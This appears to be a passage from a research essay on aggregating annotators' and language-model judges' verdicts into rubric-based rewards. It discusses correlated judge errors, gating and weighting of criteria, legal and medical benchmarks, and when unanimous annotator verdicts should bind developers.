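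### What happens when people compare notes

The urn and horse race examples both depend on information that people have not shared. If each person in the urn example hears the other's answer, each can reason as the observer did, conclude that the other drew a white ball, and switch to "even". Neither changes their answer again after hearing the other's new one, and the observer can now safely adopt the answer they agree on.

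One exchange is enough here, but Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, some case needs more. He connects this to a theorem by Robert Aumann about people who start with the same prior probabilities. If their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on, those probabilities must be equal.

Talking would also solve the two bettors' problem, and they have good reason to talk because the same bet pays them both. Brandl points out that other disagreements may remain even after people talk. For example, each duellist may know how confident the other is and still expect to win.

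If the two annotators of the letter compared notes and settled on a single forecast, one would usually report more harm than the other, so they would no longer agree. They would still agree only if that forecast were even odds, and both would then report 0.5 instead of 0.1. In the urn and the horse race, by contrast, the two people's reasons complement each other, so sharing them leads to a better agreement.

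Developers usually have annotators work separately, which keeps their information private. Mongin's observer could work backwards from the answers because the observer knew exactly what each person might have seen. Developers rarely know that, so they would have to ask annotators what they checked and found.

Contradictory explanations can also make an observer doubt people's competence. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a risky option yields 1 in states G₁ and G₂ and −2 in state B, while a safe option yields 0. Some experts are certain of G₁ and others are certain of G₂, so all of them value the risky option at 1. But at least one of the two groups must be wrong. If a decision maker therefore trusts none of the experts and thinks B has more than a one-third chance, they should choose the safe option.

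### Same label, different meaning

So far everyone has understood the question in the same way and judged sensibly on what they knew, but annotators may not always do so. Suppose they all mark the frank letter as harmless. One may count only physical injury as harm, while another also counts distress. Or they may all mean the same thing by "harm" but share a mistaken belief about how families respond to such letters. Defining harm would help with the different meanings but not with the shared mistake, which takes outside evidence to detect. Neither a definition nor evidence about families would reveal that two annotators hope for opposite outcomes.

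Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording makes language-model judges agree more with people. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and used five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. They measured how often the judges disagreed on each of 75 narrow criteria from the rubrics of three datasets. An editor model then rewrote 23 of the most contested criteria and, as a control, 23 others they had picked at random from the rest. The researchers gave the editor no human ratings.

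On SummEval, a set of expert-rated news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the control edits. An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the judges' ranking of the summaries did not move detectably closer to the experts' ranking. The correlation between the two changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, of medical conversations and casual dialogues, neither kind of agreement showed a clear change.

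Han and Kim suggest that when a criterion has several readings, the editor may choose one that all the judges can follow but that the experts did not intend. The judges' disagreement shows which criteria are ambiguous, but human labels or the original instructions are needed to determine which reading is right. However, the interval doesn't rule out a small improvement, and the editor came from the same family as three of the judges, which may have made it easier for them to interpret its wording the same way.

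Two judges also agreed on a wrong verdict in a preliminary check. The criterion was negative, requiring that a response not ask the user for more information. Both judges passed a response that only asked for more information. One correctly explained that the response should fail, but then reported the criterion as met. The other gave only a score, so its reason is unknown.

A question can have more than one legitimate reading. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who all call "1957" accurate might disagree about "1963", and a reward model that learns only the winning answer would score the other lower.

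Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants marked each of a prompt's three responses as acceptable or not, with a short justification. For 85 prompts (79%), majorities accepted at least two of the three responses. Keeping only the most accepted response to each prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. But majorities accepted A, B and C almost equally often, for 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

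The 79% is weaker evidence of different readings than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they rated. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure does show how often choosing a single winner discards a response that most participants accepted. The evidence that the discarded responses reflect coherent local or cultural readings comes from the written justifications. Justifications like these could also show whether people who accepted the same response did so for conflicting reasons.

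### Same label, same mistake

Agreement is strong evidence when people judge independently, but much weaker when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine language models share mistakes. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the most common human answer.

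The number of effective votes in a panel of k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. At this correlation, averaging nine equally good judges would cut the typical error only to about two thirds of a single judge's, rather than to one third. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

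The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. The number of effective votes was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other datasets of the same general kind, and 1.99 on a test in which the models chose the better of two responses.

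Some of these errors may be differences in interpretation, because the human majority is a doubtful standard when people disagree. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity explains little of the shortfall. Choosing one model from each family did not help either, giving 1.93 effective votes.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the number from 2.18 to 1.94. Written reasons can reveal that annotators who chose the same label disagree, but if all the judges make the same mistake, their reasons may agree too. The two people in the urn example knew more together than either did alone, whereas most of Kohli's nine judges added little to what the others contributed.

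## Rubric rewards in practice

A rubric reward is computed from a written list of criteria, each judged separately. Developers use them where no program can check an answer, as in medical advice, legal analysis or creative writing. Most published systems have a single language model judge every criterion, so they have no differing judgments to pool. The theorems on pooling matter when several judges apply the same rubric.

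### Who writes, judges and combines

Some rubrics come from experts. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models on three sets of rubrics, including those that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 6,700 yes-or-no items written by legal experts to judge how well a model advises a client. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 30 legal tasks and their rubrics from a private collection by former law-firm attorneys. Models can also write rubrics. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), one model learns both to answer prompts and to write the criteria and weights for scoring its answers.

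Weights, too, can come from several sources. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists rubric authors, preference data, correlations among criteria and adjustments during training.

Developers usually combine criterion scores with a weighted sum, giving faults negative weights and dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct dose and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and takes off 4 for an invented fact. A response with a correct dose and an invented fact, but no advice about seeing a doctor, earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Counting the criteria passed is the same rule with equal weights and yes-or-no verdicts. Another option is a gate, which cancels the credit for a criterion if some precondition fails.

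| | Author of the criteria | Judge | Combination rule | Pooling of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Benchmark authors, including physicians | One model | Weighted sum, with or without gates | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Benchmark authors | One model at a time | Average of raw or transformed scores | None |
| Li and colleagues (EvoLM) | The model in training | One small model, or five in a variant | One score for the whole rubric | After combination, in the variant |
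| Zhang and colleagues (DLawBench) | Legal experts | Three models | Share of items met | After combination |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal experts | Attorneys | Sum of points | After combination |

The last two rows are benchmarks, but developers could use the same scores as rewards. If all judges share one set of weights, developers get the same weighted sum whether they average the judges' scores before or after combining the criteria. The order can matter if they use medians, majority votes, gates or rounding.

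### Criteria that depend on each other

A weighted sum can reward something worthless. A response might cite evidence skilfully for a false claim and still get the points for using evidence. It might also lose points for leaving out a medical caveat when it gave no medical advice. Lv and colleagues call this "false credit propagation".

Their remedy starts with a graph for each rubric, which a language model draws in advance. The graph links each criterion to its preconditions. If a precondition fails, the criterion keeps only a fraction λ of its score. The fraction is 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. With one precondition, the adjusted score is

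p × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where p is the judge's score for the criterion and q is the probability that the precondition holds. If the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 but gives the facts only a 0.3 chance of being right, a strong link reduces the score to 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.40. A hard gate would reduce it to zero.

Lv and colleagues trained two language models on each type of reward and changed only the combination rule. An 8-billion-parameter judge supplied the training scores, and a larger judge from the same family graded the final models on the three benchmarks.

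| | Weighted sum | Hard gates | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Average benchmark score, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| Credit or penalty counted despite a failed precondition, as a share of the rubric's positive weight | 9.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Score kept when the precondition holds | 100% | 19% | 27% |

The third row is partly true by construction, because the same judge and graph determine both the gates and which cases count as failures. The last row shows a drawback of soft gates, which removed most of the score even when a precondition held, probably because preconditions often have preconditions of their own. Soft gates looked better in 300 cases that people labelled, where they kept 65% of the legitimate credit compared with 23% for hard gates. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the response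 from soft-gate training 73% of the time, excluding ties.

Much of the benefit doesn't require gates. When the researchers wrote each precondition into the criterion and kept the weighted sum, the average score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for soft gates. Random links scored slightly lower on HealthBench than no links.

Dependencies between criteria seem common. The model found at least one in 92% of the HealthBench rubrics, and people who checked a sample of links from all three benchmarks accepted 92% of them. A plain sum therefore often misses what the people who wrote a rubric meant. But a gate multiplies scores, which can overturn unanimous preferences when developers average the judges' scores before combining the criteria. Suppose one judge is certain that the facts are right and the evidence is missing, while another is certain that the facts are wrong and the evidence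 is present. With a strong link, the first judge gives the evidence criterion 0 and the second gives it 0.2, for an average of 0.1. If the developers average the judges' scores first, the criterion earns 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than either judge would give.

Another difficulty is that some penalties have preconditions. For example, giving medical advice can lower a response's reward because it activates the penalty for a missing caveat. Nehring's classification of combination rules doesn't cover such rubrics, because it assumes that meeting another criterion never lowers the reward. The experiments can't show how often either problem would occur, since only one judge scored each response during training.

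### Equal weights and unequal influence

Giving criteria equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. Fan and colleagues study judges whose score for a criterion is the log-probability of answering "yes" minus that of answering "no". They define a criterion's gain as its average score among responses that meet it minus its average among those that don't. If formatting scores run from −10 to 10 and tone scores from −1 to 1, formatting has ten times the gain, and so ten times the influence on the reward.

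Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious repair, can make rewards rank responses less accurately. Fan and colleagues tested this on PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each response truly meets. They measured how often the rewards ranked a whole group of responses correctly, meaning by the number of criteria each response met. With Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling lowered this share from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels.

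To explain the drop, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

reward difference = base signal + effect of unequal gains + judging noise.

The base signal is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. Unequal gains help if the better response meets the high-gain criteria and hurt if the worse one does. The judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains helped and 86.4% when they hurt. Rescaling removes the effect of unequal gains, but dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion.

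Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each prompt, they split the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and move any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. If the medians are −8 and 6, a score of 25 becomes 6 and a score of 2 stays the same. The table gives the share of groups in the right order, with equal weights. RubricHub-6 is a harder dataset with 16 criteria per prompt.

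| | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Count of criteria passed | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Average probability of "yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Average of limited scores | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Counting did badly largely because it gives many responses the same reward, and a tie counts as a failure when one response meets more criteria. Improving the judge usually helped more than improving the rule. Limited scores were not always best. On PointRubric's separate test data, the larger judge did slightly better with raw scores (81.6%) than with limited ones (81.0%). As a training reward, though, limited scores raised Mistral-7B from 43.3 to 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for raw scores.

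The study also found that the dataset's official weights were unreliable. Compared with equal weights, they lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This is little evidence about whether the weights reflect real priorities, because accuracy was measured against a standard that weights every criterion equally.

Unequal gains matter for pooling because they can differ between judges. Suppose response A meets only the formatting criterion and response B meets only the tone criterion. One judge has gains of 20 on formatting and 2 on tone, and another has gains of 2 and 20. They agree on every verdict, yet the first typically gives A the higher reward and the second gives it to B. The developers set one pair of weights, but each judge in effect applies its own. If developers pool the yes-or-no verdicts before combining them into a reward, the result can differ from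 the average of the judges' rewards, because the judges with larger gains on a criterion may also be the ones that mark a response as meeting it.

When scores are limited to a fixed range, the result also depends on whether the limits are applied before or after averaging. If two judges score a criterion at 30 and −10 and the limits are −10 and 10, limiting each score first gives an average of 0, while averaging first gives 10.

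### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge who reads all the criteria together may let a good impression on one raise the scores on the others, a halo effect that separate questions might prevent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared asking about all the criteria together with asking about each separately, using three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks with human labels, with one verdict per criterion under both methods.

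Neither method was clearly more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons, one for each model on each of nine sets of texts. In 16, the two methods were equivalent to within five points. Only two differences were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, where reading the whole rubric raised accuracy by about six points for the OpenAI and Google models.

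Switching between judging criteria together and judging them separately changed 24% of the OpenAI model's individual verdicts, 12% of the Google model's and 23% of the DeepSeek model's. Some of this is randomness, since repeating identical requests on a sample changed between 7% and 14% of verdicts. On that sample, switching methods changed more verdicts than repetition did, by about 10, 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so unannounced model updates may explain part of the gap. Judging criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

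The judges never gave an overall score, so the experiment can't show which method better reflects overall judgments. It also measured accuracy on each criterion rather than how a judge's verdicts on different criteria correlate, which affects how often pooling goes wrong. If a halo effect makes each judge approve or reject almost everything, their objections tend to fall on the same responses, and majorities on the criteria will rarely contradict a unanimous verdict.

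Rao and Callison-Burch also pooled the three models by taking the median verdict on each criterion, which is the first half of criterion-first pooling. The result was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, and on ELLIPSE it was 12.8 points worse when the models judged criteria separately. The models shared errors, which limited the gains from pooling.

To produce the human labels in the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the raters' scores on each criterion and rounded to the nearest level. On ELLIPSE, they rounded up the 47% of averages that fell exactly halfway between two levels. They didn't add up the rounded labels, but a developer who did could overturn a unanimous preference. In an invented example, one rater gives essay A scores of 3, 4, 3 and 4 on four criteria, and the other gives it 4, 3, 4 and 3. Both give essay B 4, 4, 4 and 3, so both prefer B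 by 15 to 14. But A's averages are all 3.5 and round up to 4, so A wins by 16 to 15. Adding the unrounded averages would keep B ahead.

### Pooling panels of models

In EvoLM, the rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads a small judge to score the model's newer answer above an older one. The standard version uses one judge with 1.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also trained rubric writers with five small judges. Each judge applied the whole rubric to both answers before any pooling, so all three variants were annotator-first:

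- The first averaged the judges' leads for the newer answer.
- The second added a bonus when the judges agreed on which answer was better.
- The third used the share of judges who favoured the newer answer, with a penalty for disagreement.

The team then tested how well each writer's rubrics helped three judges pick the better answer on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The five-judge variants scored higher than the single-judge version in only 8 of 18 comparisons, which doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that they consistently did better. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, the JudgeBench score fell from 40.2% to 31.1% with the agreement bonus, while the vote-based variant reached 46.2%. The vote-based variant never scored more than 0.3 points below the single-judge version. This isn't a clean test of votes against averages, since the variants also differed in how they rewarded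 agreement and correct formatting.

These benchmarks are also a weak guide to how useful a reward is in training. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics. But models trained with the rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve ability tests, compared with 59.7% for models trained with the conventional reward model.

Rewarding agreement has its own risk, because the bonus depends only on which answer each judge prefers overall. The rubric writer gets the same bonus whether five judges favour an answer for contradictory reasons or agree on every criterion. The training could therefore encourage superficial agreement, though the experiment didn't measure the judges' agreement on individual criteria.

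In DLawBench, three models from different companies judge a legal consultation against a list of items, such as whether the lawyer asked for the original will. Each judge's score is the share of items met, and the panel's score is the median of the three. A judge doesn't score models from its own company, and in those cases the panel's score is the average of the other two.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for the items on legal issues, the median and the mean differed by 0.066 on average, and by more than 0.05 in 51% of cases. They prefer the median because it works like a majority vote, so one unusually strict or lenient judge can't change the result much. The median matches a majority vote exactly for a single item, but not for a list. In the painkiller table, for example, the median share would be two thirds, while majority votes on each criterion would give a perfect score.

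DLawBench doesn't compare these two orders of pooling, and the size of the gap between mean and median doesn't show which is more accurate. In its check against human judgment, the panel's verdict matched the majority of three legal experts on 95.5% of 422 individual items. This supports the item verdicts but doesn't test the median of the shares.

### Attorneys' scores and attorneys' preferences

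JudgmentBench comes closest to comparing pooled human scores on individual criteria with pooled human overall judgments. For each of the 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues had a language model write documents at three levels of quality by asking for excellent, good or intermediate analysis. The 51 participating lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with the rubric or compared them in pairs, never both. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

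| | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation between the pooled ranking and the intended one | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pooling helps explain why the second row shows a much larger gap than the first. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. If each had a 54.2% chance, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time.

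The two average correlations differ by 0.758. On any one task they can differ by at most 2, because correlations run from −1 to 1, so the pooled rubric scores and the pooled preferences must have ranked the three levels differently on at least 12 of the 30 tasks.

The order of pooling can't explain these contradictions. All the lawyers on a task used the same point values, so averaging their totals gives the same ranking as averaging each criterion first. More likely, the criteria missed what distinguished the documents. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, documents of different quality received the same score. The lawyers may have recognised strengths that the rubric left out, such as persuasive force. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that a person's overall verdict follows from the criteria.

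The preferences aren't a perfect standard either. Better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons after reversing which document was longer. Assuming that extra length helps better and worse documents equally, they estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance. Length may reflect thorough analysis, so favoring it isn't necessarily a bias.

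The 12 tasks also don't show whether any individual lawyer would contradict their own rubric scores, because different lawyers made the two kinds of judgment on each task, and they generally saw different versions of the documents.

### How to count reversals

None of these studies counts how often pooled criteria contradict a majority or unanimous overall judgment by the same people. Such a count needs several annotators who each label the same responses both on each criterion and overall.

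At least one older dataset, with two crowdworkers and two experts, has this form, though *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* used only its overall labels. The dialogue datasets FED and USR, both from 2020, have several raters per criterion and may also be suitable. Rao and Callison-Burch say that some of their benchmarks include overall scores, but a researcher would have to check that the same raters gave both the overall and the criterion scores.

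The count could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a combination rule before looking at the results, and apply it to each annotator's own criteria. This gives every annotator a computed preference next to their stated one.
2. Pool the computed preferences across annotators. Separately, pool each criterion and apply the rule to the result.
3. Count the pairs on which these two results differ. Only the order of pooling can cause such a difference.
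4. Count the pairs on which the pooled computed preferences differ from the pooled stated ones. Here the rule or the list of criteria fails to match how annotators judge.
5. Report both counts separately for unanimous and divided pairs, and repeat them with other rules, such as means, medians and gates.

Comparing the pooled criteria with the stated preferences, without the computed preferences, would not separate the two causes of contradictions. JudgmentBench shows that a poor match between criteria and overall judgments could easily account for most of the contradictions counted. Some annotators should also label the same pairs twice, because careless labels produce contradictions too.

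Suppose the rule prefers whichever response wins on more of three criteria. Strict majorities on the criteria can then never contradict a unanimous computed preference, so finding no contradictions would only confirm Nehring's result. The dataset with two crowdworkers and two experts could still show how often pooled criteria contradict a majority preference that is not unanimous. It could also test stricter rules, such as one that prefers a response only if it is better on all three criteria.

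DLawBench's human labels allow a smaller test that doesn't require overall judgments. Three experts judged nearly all of the 422 items, which came from 40 consultations. For each consultation, a researcher could calculate the share of items each expert accepted, then compare the median of those shares with the share of items that a majority accepted. This would measure how much scores change depending on whether the researcher combines items or experts' labels first, but not whether either score matches what the experts thought of the consultation as a whole.

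Detecting rare reversals requires many responses. At the rates calculated earlier for three annotators with independent verdicts, 1,000 responses would produce about three reversals of a unanimous fail if the rubric had three necessary criteria, and about 130 if it had ten. HealthBench's rubrics average more than eleven criteria, so having several physicians apply them and also give an overall verdict would be a much more sensitive test than relabelling a dataset with three criteria.

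## When unanimity should bind, and which pooling rule to use

A response can pass when developers pool the criteria, even though every annotator would fail it. The theorems show when this can happen, but which result the developers should use depends on why the annotators' judgments count.

### Deciding for oneself and for others

Nehring argues that a unanimous verdict is compelling when people decide about their own shared interests, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision on someone else's behalf. In his example, two people can make a joint investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise.

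| | Chance of first event | Chance of second event | Chance of both | Expected payback per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | $0.90 |
| Investor 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | $0.90 |
| Averaged separately | 50% | 50% | 25% | $2.50 |

Each investor expects to lose money, but pooling their estimates for the two events separately makes the investment look excellent. Nehring assumes that both investors know this and have nothing left to discuss, so the pooled estimate gives them no new information.

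If the money is their own, Nehring thinks they should not invest. Anyone who insisted on the pooled 25% would be telling both investors that their beliefs are wrong. That claim has some support if rational people must start with the same prior probabilities, since Aumann's theorem then rules out such a disagreement. Nehring describes a pluralist reply, that rational people can start from different priors, and a liberal reply, that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

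Suppose instead that the two people are trustees managing a child's money. According to Nehring, their agreement no longer settles the matter. They have no personal stake, so their preferences don't count in themselves, and the right to make mistakes doesn't extend to someone else's money. The pluralist reply no longer works either, because nobody is asking either trustee to believe the pooled figure, which is the group's summary of what its members think.

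Nehring argues that the trustees' agreement adds no further evidence that the investment will fail if the events are independent and each trustee's view of the investment follows from their views of the events. Similarly, three annotators each failed the painkiller response on a different criterion. If one annotator had made all three objections and the other two had made none, the overall vote would have been a two-to-one pass instead of a unanimous fail, but each criterion would still have had two supporters and one opponent. If the criteria are independent and the annotators equally reliable, the evidence about the response is the same in both cases, so the verdict should be the same.

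This argument favours deciding by the criteria, but not necessarily by majority vote, because majorities on every criterion can be weak evidence that a response meets them all. Suppose the response starts with an even chance of meeting each criterion, and each annotator's verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right. If each criterion passes by two votes to one, the response has an 80% chance of meeting each one and a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of meeting all three. If annotators are right only 75% of the time, the chance of meeting all three falls to 42%, and the unanimous "fail" is more likely to be right. If responses meet each criterion 90% of the time and annotators are right 80% of the time, the chance of meeting all three rises to 92%.

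The trustees' decision also depends on the pooling formula. If they take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each event, they get 30% for each and a 9% chance of both happening, so they refuse to invest. Shared responsibility permits a group to override its members' unanimous verdict, but it doesn't justify any particular formula that does so.

Nehring also acknowledges the paradox that a sole trustee with either person's beliefs should refuse the investment, yet two trustees together might rightly make it. He concludes that a group with shared responsibility acts as an agent in its own right. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because a sole trustee who knows what an equally competent colleague believes also seems to have a reason to consider that colleague's beliefs.

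Most annotators are more like trustees than investors, because they judge responses that other people will read. Users who rate answers to their own questions are closer to investors, but a reward model applies their ratings to other users too. Nehring leaves these mixed cases open.

### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. Each has different implications when the criteria and the overall verdict conflict.

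In the first role, extension, annotators apply the developers' standards to cases that the developers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, neither result binds the developers, who can look at the response and overrule everyone. A conflict suggests that the combination rule doesn't express what the developers want, or that the annotators misunderstood it.

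In the second role, annotators provide evidence about something the developers don't already know. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose is correct, Nehring's argument about trustees applies, and the developers can decide by the criteria. If the question is instead what a community thinks, the developers want to know the overall verdict itself. When every member of a representative sample finds a joke offensive, the community probably does too, even if majorities reject each reason on the developers' list. For such questions, Coyne recommends recording the share of annotators who hold each view, because a yes-or-no label would hide the division of opinion.

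In the third role, annotators have authority. They give developers a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and thinks they need to be a random or representative sample of the population. The developers must also have agreed to let them decide.

Whether a unanimous verdict binds the developers then depends on what they delegated. If they asked the panel to decide whether each response is acceptable, they can't use its votes on the criteria to override its verdict. If they asked it to choose the criteria and the combination rule, they should apply that rule even when the panel dislikes a result. If they asked for both, someone has to say in advance which prevails. Because the panel decides on other people's behalf, Nehring's argument might justify it in preferring its pooled reasons to its unanimous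 verdict, but that choice would be the panel's, not the developers'.

Coyne thinks the roles of authority and extension are incompatible, because developers who remove annotators for disagreeing with them destroy the independence that gives the panel its authority. A panel can combine authority with evidence, as a jury does. Many instructions don't make clear which role annotators have. An annotator asked to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards, so annotators may agree unanimously on a label while applying different standards.

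### Splitting the label by role

Because annotators should play different roles for different qualities of a response, Coyne advises developers to have each quality judged separately, with its own annotators, instructions and pooling method. Developers could set the style themselves and have annotators judge it as the developers would. They could ask knowledgeable people about medication doses and a cross-section of the community about offensive language. A representative panel could decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election.

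This plan can't also guarantee that the reward respects unanimous verdicts. It would often leave two criteria with no judge in common, which is the situation in Nehring's theorem about specialists.

However, Coyne's roles also explain why some of these conflicts don't matter. Suppose the representative panel decides that the model should say who won the election, and fact-checkers confirm that a response names the right winner. If every panel member rejects the response because they believe someone else won, their unanimity isn't binding, since they had authority over whether the model should answer but not over who won. An overall verdict often includes judgments that the annotator has no special standing to make.

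The advice works less well for qualities that interact, such as accuracy and detail, because annotators who judge detail alone may reward detailed answers that are wrong. Developers would have to include these interactions in the combination rule, which brings back the problems of gates and products.

Coyne suggests that developers settle the weights by asking again whether conflicts between values call for extension, evidence or authority. The answer can determine who may choose the rule, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because Nehring's impossibility results apply whether a developer or a legislature chooses the rule.

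Developers could have a few people judge a sample of responses on every quality and overall, then check how often the combined result differs from their overall judgments. This could reveal conflicts that would stay hidden if different people judged each quality.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species even though some value nature for itself and others value its usefulness to humans. Sunstein argues that such agreements let people who disagree deeply live and work together without having to defeat one another's convictions. If this is right, demanding shared reasons would rule out much of the agreement that a divided society can reach.

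*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) uses agreement of this kind to choose principles for a language model. Members of the public voted on statements about how AI should behave, without having to explain their votes, and the researchers grouped voters with similar opinions. They scored each statement by estimating the chance that a random member of each group would agree with it, then multiplying those chances together. With two groups, a statement scores 0.64 if 80% of each group agree, but 0.60 if everyone in one group and 60% of the other agree, so the score favours statements that appeal across groups.

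Reward models, however, extend labels to responses that nobody has judged. Two people who agree about one case can disagree about the next, depending on their reasons. In the earlier example of brief responses with warnings, annotators with different priorities gave identical training labels but wanted different things from new responses. Sunstein's defence therefore supports following a unanimous label on the response that was judged more than it supports training a reward model on that label. Agreement on written principles covers more cases, but does not settle how to combine the principles when they conflict.

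Respect for people's choices is another reason to honour unanimity, since overriding a preference everyone shares seems presumptuous even if their reasons clash. But annotators usually choose on behalf of users, so respecting the annotators' choices isn't the same as respecting the people the response affects.

A forced label may not record a real choice. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several priorities and can't always trade them off. Someone forced to choose between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their mother may have no settled answer and may pick arbitrarily. Someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag is merely indifferent, but a forced comparison records both cases the same way. Three annotators could therefore give identical labels even though each was torn.

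Overriding everyone also makes a decision less legitimate. Collective reasons can help to justify a decision to people who voted against it, or to protect a minority. Nehring sees no point in using them to overrule a unanimous group deciding about its own interests, since nobody in it needs persuading. But even when annotators are unanimous, users may still object. Developers who pass the painkiller response could at least tell those users that two out of three annotators rejected each objection to it.

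Another defence applies when we don't know which annotator is right. If any one of the three annotators is right about all the criteria, the painkiller response should fail. In the sibling example, the frank letter is good advice if either Annotator 1 or Annotator 2 is right about both its outcome and the value of that outcome, so we don't need to know which of them to believe.

This works only if someone's whole view is correct. The painkiller response passes if the majority is right on every criterion, and the letter is bad advice if Annotator 1 is right about the outcome and Annotator 2 is right about its value. How much weight unanimity deserves therefore depends on whether each annotator tends to be right or wrong on all the criteria together. It deserves considerable weight if the annotators follow rival schools of medicine and one school is right throughout. But if each annotator makes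 separate mistakes on separate criteria, a mixture of their views may well be closer to the truth than any single annotator's view.

### Preferences as information

Most of these defences assume that a reward should satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They distinguish three meanings of "preference": what people say when a researcher asks them, what would be best for them personally, and what they judge best all things considered.

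Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The pooled answers measure how much users would enjoy the model, not whether it should produce the stories. Even a unanimous yes wouldn't settle that second question, because the copyright holders have a claim too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might give copyright holders a veto, or give extra weight to the people whom a harm would affect most.

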